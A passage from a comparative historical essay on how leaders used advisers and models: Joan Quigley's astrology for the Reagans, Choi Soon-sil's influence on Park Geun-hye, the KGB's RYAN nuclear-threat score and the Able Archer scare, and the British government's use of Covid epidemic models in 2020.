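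Quigley's *What Does Joan Say?* (1990) instead emphasized her influence. She had a book to sell, and being known as the woman behind a successful president would be good for business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Quigley's Reign as Queen of Charts* (1990), she claims to have put the Teflon in the "Teflon presidency", a nickname referring to Reagan's ability to escape blame. The encyclopedia entry *Joan Quigley* reports that she also claimed absolute control over the president's movements.

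According to all three books, Nancy Reagan consulted Quigley regularly and the president's schedule changed as a result. Their agreement is better evidence than any single account, because the three writers disliked one another and had no reason to support each other's stories.

### Timing and policy

The INF Treaty would have eliminated the same missiles if Reagan had signed it at a different time, but Quigley claimed to have influenced policy as well as timing. She said her reading of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's horoscope helped persuade Reagan to stop treating the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". Her sister later made a similar claim, according to the website We Are The Mighty.

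The order of events counts against this. Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up these missiles, more than three years before Gorbachev took power. By 1985 his secretary of state, George Shultz, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, both favoured dealing with Gorbachev. If Quigley gave similar advice, Reagan would probably have done much the same without it.

Timing can still affect policy, as Nicias found at Syracuse. Regan considered the president's schedule the most powerful tool in the White House, and the Contra speech shows why. The House of Representatives was due to vote on the Contra money on 20 March, but the warnings on the calendar covered every day from 7 to 25 March. If Reagan had avoided public appearances throughout, he could not have made his televised case before the vote. He gave the speech and lost by 222 votes to 210.

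### What Choi Soon-sil received and did

Park Geun-hye, the daughter of the former dictator Park Chung-hee, won South Korea's presidential election in December 2012. Choi had been her confidante for many years. On 24 October 2016, the press reported that Choi had received secret documents from the president's office. In an address to the nation the next day, Park admitted taking Choi's advice on the wording of some speeches and publicity material, but said that she had stopped once her office was fully staffed (Kim, 2018, *Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism in Political Dynamics*).

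The Constitutional Court found that Choi had done far more than this. *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated*, by the lawyer and blogger The Korean (2017), translates the summary that the acting chief justice read out in court. From January 2013 to April 2016, a presidential secretary passed Choi reports on appointments, papers for cabinet meetings, travel itineraries and briefing notes for a meeting with the US secretary of state. Choi commented on the documents, edited some and adjusted Park's schedule. The leaks continued for more than three years of Park's presidency, which is hard to reconcile with her explanation about staffing.

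Choi also recommended people for public office. Park made one of them a vice minister of culture and sport, and he sent Choi classified documents from his ministry and tried to work her comments into its policies.

Choi made money from some of this influence. On Park's instructions, an aide arranged for large companies to fund two foundations, Mir and K-Sports, which received 77.4 billion won between them, well over US$60 million. Park and Choi decided how the foundations spent the money, and the companies had no say. Choi steered contracts to firms she controlled. The same aide asked the telecommunications company KT to hire two people at Choi's request, and KT then gave 6.8 billion won of work to Choi's advertising agency, Playground.

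The contracts are much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the three American memoirs. Hyundai and Kia, for example, awarded Playground work worth 900 million won after a presidential aide gave Hyundai the agency's brochure. Playground had almost no history, and it is hard to see why the carmakers would have chosen it without pressure from Park's office. Choi's effect on foreign policy is less clear, because we cannot tell from her edits to a briefing paper what Park would otherwise have said.

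### What the court decided

The National Assembly impeached Park on 9 December 2016 by 234 votes out of 300, and the court removed her on 10 March 2017 by a unanimous vote of its eight justices. It applied a test from 2004, when it declined to remove President Roh Moo-hyun. The court first asks whether the president violated the constitution or another law while carrying out official duties, and then whether the violation was grave enough to justify removal. To decide the second question, it weighs the damage to the constitutional order and any betrayal of the public's trust against the harm of removing an elected president. Roh had broken the law three times, partly by supporting a party before an election, but the court did not consider this grave enough.

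The justices rejected three of the four groups of charges against Park. The evidence did not prove that she had punished culture ministry officials for getting in Choi's way, or that she had pressed for the head of a newspaper to be fired. The third charge concerned the *Sewol*, a ferry that sank in April 2014 with the loss of 304 lives while Park remained at her residence. The court held that incompetence and mistaken policies are not grounds for removing a president, and it did not decide whether she had done her job properly that day. A leader who openly follows a foolish adviser may therefore not be removable under this test.

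On the remaining charge, the court found that Park had used her office for Choi's private benefit, infringed the property rights and business freedom of companies, and allowed confidential documents to leak. It did not list asking a friend for advice among the violations. The justices considered the violations grave partly because Park had hidden them. They reasoned that the people delegate power to a president, who must use it openly so that they can judge how well she uses it. Park had concealed Choi's role, denied it whenever questions arose and attacked the people who asked, so neither the National Assembly nor the press could act as a check. The court said this undermined "the principle of representative democracy and the rule of law", in the translation quoted in *Impeachment of the President as Revolution under the Rule of Law* (Yun, 2020).

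A Korean legal article, *대통령의 국민주권주의 위반* ("The President's Violation of Popular Sovereignty"), makes a stricter argument. It holds that legitimacy must pass in an unbroken chain from the people to whoever exercises state power, and that a president who helps a private person break that chain is at fault, however small a part of state business is affected. On this view, Choi's involvement could have been grounds for impeachment even if Park had gained nothing from it.

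Taken literally, the argument seems to condemn every president, since they all talk to friends and relatives whom nobody elected. It is more convincing when limited to private people who gain real authority, as Choi clearly did when she ran the foundations. Her editing of speeches is harder to judge, because Park could in principle have rejected the changes. The court did not need to define exactly when advice becomes authority, since it could also cite profit and concealment.

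Kim, who worked at the court's research institute, also doubts that the test is purely legal. About 70% of Koreans opposed Roh's impeachment, and more than 80% supported Park's, so the court sided with the majority both times. Park's violations were also much more serious, so this does not show that the justices followed the polls. But if betrayal of the public's trust is part of the test, a popular president with the same secret adviser might have a better chance of staying in office.

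### Secrecy, checking and accountability

The Reagans kept Quigley secret largely to avoid ridicule. In her memoir, Nancy Reagan recalled her husband warning her that consulting an astrologer might look odd if it came out. Park's secrecy also protected a flow of money and confidential documents. Quigley's role carried a security risk too, because she discussed the future movements of a president who had narrowly survived an assassination attempt. The Korean court counted Park's schedules among the information that may qualify as official secrets. A president who pasted such information into a chatbot would raise a similar problem. Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's current president, says he consults Google's Gemini.

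Assyrian kings gave the same question to more than one diviner, but nobody seems to have checked Quigley's warnings against another source, such as by comparing her bad days with the Secret Service's threat assessments. Park's aides were in a better position to judge Choi's requests, which involved ordinary matters such as jobs and contracts, but they carried them out anyway. The companies that received these requests could hardly refuse the president's office.

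Quigley faced no legal penalty, while Choi eventually received an 18-year prison sentence. Their outcomes differed mostly because of what they did with their access. Korean courts sentenced Park to a total of 22 years, but she left prison after a presidential pardon in December 2021. The quality of the evidence also differed. The Korean court examined 48,000 pages of documents and heard 26 witnesses, while Regan, Nancy Reagan and Quigley made their competing claims in books, without cross-examination.

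One of the Korean justices, Ahn Chang-ho, wrote in a separate opinion that the concentration of power in an "imperial presidency" had made Park's violations possible. The president could not face criminal prosecution while in office and, with a single five-year term, never had to seek re-election. Park's removal left those rules in place for her successor.

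## The Soviet computer model that measured the danger of nuclear attack

While Joan Quigley was choosing dates for Ronald Reagan, Soviet leaders were receiving a monthly score that compared their country's power with America's. The KGB, their security and intelligence service, calculated the score on a computer and treated a low one as a warning that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. It also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Both efforts were called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise".

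Most of the public evidence about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Officials released the report in October 2015 but blacked out many passages about its sources, and the board often qualifies its claims with "reportedly". The figures for the model therefore depend on informants whose reliability outsiders cannot judge.

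### A score for national power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without one. Military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 items, each with its own weight, based on the factors they believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

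The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of that figure.

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

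Some KGB officers had expected new technology to raise the score, but the score fell. The report includes a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score dropping below 40. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no connection to military operations.

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger than the Soviet Union. The computer model estimated each side's strength but could not measure American intentions, so its score would have been the same whether the president was planning a nuclear war or had no interest in starting one.

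The weights were also a matter of judgement. Suppose Soviet military power was 80% of America's and the Soviet economy was 40% of America's. With equal weights the score would be 60, which the KGB considered safe. If the economy had three quarters of the weight, the same figures would give 50. Industry mattered a great deal in the Second World War, when the Soviet Union had years to build tanks, but it matters much less in deterring a nuclear attack, which might be over in hours. Since the weights are not public, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall to 45 came from missiles and how much from a stagnant economy.

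The missiles alone gave Soviet planners some reason to worry. American intelligence ran simulations which suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The board believed that the KGB's model would have shown much the same. But a quarter is still about 1,500 warheads, more than enough to give an American president reason not to attack.

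The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month, though only a few members seem to have discussed them. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made a number from a computer more convincing to them. The leaders could not realistically have checked 40,000 items, about four times the number of entries in the Assyrian omen collections. This gave the specialists who chose the weights considerable influence over how threatened the leaders felt.

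It is much harder to say whether the score changed any decision. Soviet forces did prepare for a surprise attack in these years. For example, they shortened the time submarines needed to launch their missiles. But Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm. They calculated that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to station in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. They might well have taken the same precautions without the model.

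### How officers abroad fed Moscow's fears

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to decide what officers abroad should look for. Some officers felt the rush produced poor instructions.

A detailed version of the instructions reached the KGB's London station in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published them. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to watch the places where the British would make nuclear decisions, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky reproduced only the first page in Russian, so readers have to trust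 his English version of the rest, but files from several former Soviet allies broadly support it.

None of the London officers who reported on politics believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. But according to Gordievsky, officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and London had already been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

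The reports then lost their context on the way to Moscow, because KGB stations did not usually name their specific sources. In March 1984, the London station took a story from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken it for secret intelligence.

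Moscow also praised officers for the wrong kind of report. Blood drives were on the list of warning signs, so officers in London passed on a story about a local campaign for donors, and headquarters singled it out as especially interesting. Such praise encouraged officers to send more reports. Headquarters treated these as further evidence of danger and demanded still more. Gordievsky called it "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

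British hospitals need blood whether or not NATO is about to attack, so an appeal for donors is about as likely in peacetime as before a war. Like Esarhaddon's second sheep, such an appeal should have left Moscow's estimate unchanged. Moscow had also pressed its allies' intelligence services to collect the same kinds of information. If officers in London and Prague both found what Moscow had told them to look for, their agreement was weak evidence about NATO.

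The instructions did contain one sensible safeguard, a requirement that officers report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. A long run of uneventful reports would have been evidence against an attack. But officers in London often failed to send the reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding them.

The best-documented examples of this loop date from early 1984, so they are weaker evidence about what Moscow believed in 1983. The East German files suggest that much of the system was still unfinished in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, telling the East Germans in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The final list of 292 warning signs, which included unusually full car parks at the White House, was not complete until 1986.

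Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, privately considered the project a waste of time. Schaefer and colleagues report that in notes on an August 1984 meeting with the KGB, he urged analysts to keep asking whether events really amounted to a crisis. But his service began systematic collection the following year. By then the KGB had created 300 posts for handling the reports, and it was still compiling monthly summaries in April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

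### How close Able Archer came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In the exercise's fictional war, fighting spread from Yemen until Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway had fallen to the Soviet Union (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Real relations between the Soviet Union and the West were also very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Andropov, who by then led the Soviet Union, was gravely ill.

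Soviet forces reacted more strongly to this exercise than to earlier versions. According to the board, they flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded most other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it could not gauge how deeply. It noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation.

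Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, goes further, arguing that the Soviets mistook the exercise for the prelude to a real attack. In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, he points out that several events that autumn match signs in the RYAN catalogue. The Americans flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, staff put on protective suits, and NATO used a new format for nuclear orders. But the catalogue dates from after the exercise, and most of the East German files on RYAN do not discuss Able Archer.

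Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. Most accounts of a near-war go back to Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram, sent on 8 or 9 November, about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram. The board also mentions it, with the same uncertainty about the date, which suggests its information came from him. Later authors have cited Gordievsky and one another, so many of their books may depend largely on his memory.

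The reports that Miles found in East German and Czechoslovak archives are calm in tone. East German officers knew the exercise's scenario beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but it spent its first meeting after Able Archer on domestic business.

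Miles's argument from timing is less convincing. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, and that frightened leaders would have kept their forces ready at that point. But the board's dates suggest that the alert may have lasted a day or two longer, and Miles elsewhere dates the simulated nuclear use to 7–11 November. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise began. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American air force report to correct an article that said it started on 2 November.

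Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that nobody would have trusted it with such a decision. This is hard to reconcile with the board's account of a model that had been producing scores since the late 1970s. The two sources may be describing different programs, one that compared national power and a later one for processing warning signs.

Neither side has the documents that would settle the matter, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and Allied files cannot show what a few sick and secretive men in Moscow believed. Retired Soviet generals have reason to deny that they panicked, and a defector has reason to stress the importance of his secrets. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argues from State Department documents released after Miles's article that top Soviet leaders thought the exercise was real. But Miles's main objection, that American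 opinions about Soviet fears do not prove those fears existed, applies to these documents too. There is good evidence that some Soviet air units prepared for nuclear operations, but little evidence that leaders in Moscow came close to ordering an attack.

Reagan's own advisers were too confident when they told him, in two intelligence estimates in 1984, that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought analysts should instead have set out each plausible interpretation, along with how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the president wrongly rejected it. An analyst could reasonably have thought the Soviets were probably bluffing and still have advised caution, because provoking a frightened opponent would be far worse than humouring a bluffing one. The KGB's monthly score had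 a similar defect, since a single number gave the Politburo no alternative explanation to consider.

### Missile alarms that people dismissed

Warning computers have also raised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert within minutes.

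On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar put 2s in place of 0s in warning messages, so the screens showed changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected nothing. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that during one of these alarms President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates links the story to the training data, but the time he gives, three in the morning, fits the 1980 alarm better.

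The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer. A new satellite system reported American missiles approaching, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was wrong. He later said that the system had shown five missiles and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he breached protocol by not informing his superiors. But according to Miles, the General Staff accepted his conclusion at once, which implies that someone had told them.

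Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack, since commanders who feared one would have challenged Petrov. That is reasonable, but it is easier to agree with an officer who says an alarm is false than to overrule one who says it is real. Nobody knows what the General Staff would have done if Petrov had reported an attack, though they might have waited for the ground radars to confirm it.

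All the alarms in these cases were false, so the fact that the people on duty were right to doubt the machine does not show how well people distinguish a false alarm from a real one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right just as often. The cases do show the value of a second source that does not share the first one's faults. The Americans could check satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, while Petrov had to rely much more on his own judgement.

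Survival is also poor evidence that the danger was small. If the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had each had a one in five chance of starting a nuclear war, the world would still have come through all three about half the time. If one of them had led to war, few historians might have survived to record it. A frightening story doesn't prove that the danger was large either, because several other people might have stopped the mistake later.

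The same uncertainty applies to the advice of Leonard Perroots, the American air force intelligence chief in Europe during Able Archer. He saw signs that Soviet forces were on alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. The board thought that he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. A matching American alert could have looked like the attack those leaders expected if they were afraid, but it would probably have made little difference if Miles is right.

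## Epidemic models and the British government's decisions in 2020

The British government's use of epidemic models in 2020 is much better documented than the Soviet leadership's use of the KGB's monthly score, and historians still can't tell whether that score changed any Soviet decision. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, obtained ministers' messages, committee minutes and private notes by the government's chief scientific adviser, and questioned most of the people involved. Its evidence covers the decisions by Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to order a national lockdown in March 2020 and to reject a shorter one that September.

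### How an epidemic model works

An epidemic model starts with assumptions about how fast a disease spreads and how severe it is. The usual measure of spread is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, 100 infections lead to 200 new ones, then 400, then 800. The epidemic shrinks only when immunity, caution or restrictions push R below 1.

The assumptions about severity turn infections into patients and deaths. The most famous British example is *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020 and which most people call Report 9. If nobody did anything to stop the virus, the team expected about 81% of the population to catch it, and it assumed that 0.9% of those infected would die. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so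 a rough version of the sum is:

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

The full model, which treated age groups separately, gave an estimate of about 510,000 deaths. The team also assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 30% of those would need critical care, which comes to roughly 700,000 critical patients. The number of beds needed at once depends on how quickly people are infected, so slowing an epidemic can relieve hospitals even if it prevents few infections.

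Ferguson's team used a microsimulation, a program that creates an artificial population and places people in households, schools and workplaces. To represent a school closure or a quarantine, the team changed the simulated people's contacts and reran the simulation. The team compared three broad strategies.

| Strategy | What it involved | Result in the model for Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| No action | No restrictions, and people behave as usual | About 510,000 deaths, with peak demand for critical care over 30 times capacity |
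| Mitigation | Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s apart from others for some months | About 250,000 deaths, with peak demand still at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression | Distancing for everyone as well, and closing schools and universities, on and off until a vaccine arrived | Under 50,000 deaths over two years with all the measures in use |

The first row assumes that people would not change their behaviour even as those around them died, which the team itself called unlikely. Its figure was still the most widely repeated. Two days later, Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), an entry in a digest for doctors, summarised the report by quoting only its sentence about taking no action.

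Outsiders could eventually check the arithmetic, because *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files needed to reproduce the main British tables. CODECHECK, a scheme for testing whether published code gives the published results, issued a certificate for them. Nobody could check the KGB's model this way. However, reproducing a table does not show that the assumptions behind it were right.

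### From the modellers to the prime minister

Teams at Imperial, Warwick, Exeter, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities modelled the epidemic. They compared results in a committee called SPI-M-O, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE's two chairs, chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and chief medical officer for England Chris Whitty, then briefed Johnson.

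In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) praises the quality of SAGE's advice but describes how much of it failed to reach ministers. Using several teams was a sensible precaution, like Sennacherib's use of separate groups of diviners, except that these advisers had some real information. But the teams worked from much the same patchy data. Leon Danon, a modeller on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that Imperial and the London School dominated the committee, which made its advice less robust.

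SAGE condensed its discussions into minutes that set out a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, another modeller, thought this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would just ask which scientist to believe. He is probably right about a busy prime minister, but SAGE could have kept its single view and stated how sure it was. It stated its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty later said it should have done so from the start.

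Reaching agreement also took time, though Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said it added at most two days. If infections double every three days, they grow by almost 60% in two days. Hallett still judged the delay worthwhile because the process produced advice that several disciplines had tested.

The most serious omission was a lockdown. John Edmunds of the London School said that SPI-M-O was slow to model one in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not told the scientists what they were trying to achieve or what they would rule out, so the modellers guessed. Ministers knew that China and Italy had imposed lockdowns, but in early March they had no detailed estimate of what one would do in Britain. Advisers who try to be realistic can narrow a leader's choices without meaning to.

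Information did not pass from ministers back to the scientists either. Whitty and Vallance deliberately kept ministers' discussions from SAGE to protect the group's independence. One behavioural scientist said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

### The decision to lock down in March

At the beginning of March the government hoped to slow the epidemic rather than stop it, and its scientists broadly agreed. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's findings that the scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised saving restrictions until nearer the peak. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, later claimed in a statement reported by the BBC that the experts were "completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020. The Inquiry also criticised Cummings, so he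 had a reason to shift the blame, but its findings partly support him on this point.

On 10 March, Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street. He later said he would not have sent it if he had been satisfied that his views were getting through. Emails among Ferguson and two other scientists on 12 March included calls for "much more stringent control measures", though "not necessarily now but then very soon". Whitty insisted in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he and Vallance had passed on these concerns accurately.

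By then Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Whitty thought that many people in Downing Street, not just one or two, failed to grasp what exponential growth would do to such small numbers. The rule is:

cases after *t* days = cases now × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

Here *T* is the doubling time in days. In three weeks, 590 cases would become about 6,700 if they doubled every six days, and about 75,500 if they doubled every three days. A minister who heard only the current total would miss this difference. Johnson apparently found the idea hard even after months of briefings. On 22 July, Vallance wrote in his notes that the prime minister had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

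By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as scientists had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Around the same time, Johnson's aides sketched the epidemic on whiteboards in Downing Street. One graph, described in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, suggested that with no restrictions more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. On 16 March, Johnson advised the public to avoid unnecessary contact and asked households with symptoms to stay at home. Schools closed to most pupils on 20 March, and Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

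Report 9 came out on the same day as the first broad restrictions, after opinion in Downing Street had already shifted, though it often gets the credit for this change of course. The modelling behind it probably mattered more than its publication, since Ferguson's team wrote that the results had already informed policy in the preceding weeks. But hospital data and the news from Italy also supported a lockdown, so the government might well have imposed one without Imperial's model, perhaps a few days later.

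### The lockdown Johnson declined in September

Cases fell over the summer and then began to rise again. On 17 September, SAGE estimated that R was between 1.1 and 1.4, according to *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020). Small differences in R compound. If each round of infection takes five and a half days, then after eight rounds, or about six weeks, 100 new infections per round would grow to 214 with an R of 1.1 and to 1,476 with an R of 1.4.

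Four days later, SAGE warned that infections might be doubling as often as every seven days (*SAGE 58 minutes* (2020)). A seven-day doubling time implies an R of about 1.7 on the same assumption about timing, which is above SAGE's range. Estimates of R tend to lag behind events, so the two figures need not conflict, but a minister could reasonably have asked which one to plan for.

SAGE's shortlist of measures to consider at once began with a "circuit-breaker", a lockdown of two or three weeks that would bring infections back to a low level. On 24 September, SAGE added that measures would work better the earlier they began, according to minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

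Johnson had more advisers to choose from than in March. On 20 September he met several scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford University and Anders Tegnell, who had led Sweden's much looser response. A Treasury paper advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a circuit-breaker. Johnson chose milder measures, including a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs and restaurants. The BBC's *Covid* reported that SAGE had already judged such curfews "likely to have a marginal impact".

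Johnson was sensible to hear from dissenters, especially when SAGE's minutes left them out. It is less clear whether he wanted to test the advice or to find support for what he already preferred. Experiments show that officials, like other people, are prone to seeking such support.

In October he also raised a reasonable objection, asking what the government would achieve by damaging the economy if it did not know how many times it would have to do so again. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, found it very difficult to judge the strength of the evidence in SAGE's papers and thought the circuit-breaker needed more consideration. Wales tried a two-week version from 23 October, and infections there were rising again within weeks of its end. The Inquiry believes the Welsh government began it too late and ended it too soon.

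Johnson had no estimate of the economic cost of waiting. In its paper, the Treasury called a circuit-breaker "catastrophic" and "severe" but did not analyse what an uncontrolled second wave would do to businesses. Officials had no model of the economic cost of a lockdown, and the Treasury doubted that it could produce a meaningful one. Johnson therefore had to weigh figures for infections against verbal descriptions of the economic damage. In October he was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

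England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November anyway. The Inquiry concluded that a circuit-breaker in late September or early October could have shortened this lockdown or possibly made it unnecessary. Hallett called the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable". In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, the health researcher Christina Pagel notes that more than twice as many people went into hospital in England's second wave as in its first. But the more infectious Alpha variant spread rapidly late in the year, so a short lockdown in September could not have prevented all those admissions.

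### When a scenario passes for a forecast

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as next week's hospital admissions, while a scenario describes what would happen under particular conditions. Report 9 estimated 510,000 deaths in a scenario where nobody reacted to the virus. People and governments did react, so the smaller number who died does not prove that estimate wrong.

Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp this distinction. The clearest case was at the end of October 2020, when the government publicly justified the second lockdown partly with draft "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. One of them reached about 4,000 deaths a day. Deaths that winter peaked at less than half that level, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. Whitty said that the scenarios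 "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions". Ferguson complained that critics had cast modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

The modellers' defence is correct, but it can make a model very hard to prove wrong. They can call the scenario a fair warning if deaths are high, and say the warning worked if deaths are low. Delphi's priests had a similar advantage when they told Croesus that a great empire would fall. Unlike a prophecy, however, an epidemic model has parts that outsiders can test separately. They can check the assumed death rate against infection surveys, and the same teams' short-term forecasts against what happened a week later.

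People's behaviour is the weakest of these parts. Most models held it constant except where a restriction changed it, and Ferguson admitted that nobody knew how to predict it well. Comparing a lockdown with no action therefore attributes to the lockdown the effects of what people would have done on their own. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) list "Lockdown vs 'do nothing'" among the false choices of the pandemic. Ministers needed to compare a lockdown with moderate restrictions and a frightened public, which was much harder to model.

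### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most widely quoted finding itself came from a model. Hallett concluded that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the Inquiry's executive summary, modelling had "established" that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from work by Ferguson's team.

Critics objected at once. In spiked's *‘The Covid inquiry is a waste of time and of £200million’* (2025), Michael Simmons of the *Spectator* calls the figure "total nonsense". An article in UnHerd (2025) argues that one week could not have halved the deaths, and cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Heneghan and his colleague Tom Jefferson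 complained that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact. None of the main experts in this dispute is neutral, since Ferguson had urged faster action in March and Heneghan was among the dissenters Johnson consulted in September.

A halving is more plausible than it sounds. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, restrictions imposed a week earlier would have begun with a quarter as many infections. An average across many countries, which locked down at different stages of their epidemics, is weak evidence against this. A stronger objection is that infections may have been falling before the lockdown because people had already changed their behaviour. Wood and colleagues note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April. Death follows infection by about three weeks on average, which would put the peak of fatal infections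 around 20 March, after the advice of 16 March but before the lockdown. The delay varies widely between patients, so this estimate isn't conclusive either.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter from February 2026, accepts the Inquiry's right to its conclusions but objects to the word "established", which hid the uncertainty in the model. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the model compared, and learned that he had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so that the advice would have begun on 9 March. The figure of 23,000 therefore measures the effect of moving both. If Johnson had only replaced the advice of 16 March with a lockdown, that would presumably have saved fewer lives.

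The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was "too definitive". He pointed out that the full report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. This is a fair defence of the conclusion, but the Inquiry had still published the result of a "what if" calculation as fact, which was much the same mistake as the ministers it criticised had made.

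### Who answered for the decisions

Ministers made the decisions but often described them as the scientists'. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett thought this obscured their responsibility, and Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said they had used the phrase as a "shield". Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the slogan's limits by 28 February, because many of the choices were moral and political, but his government kept using it.

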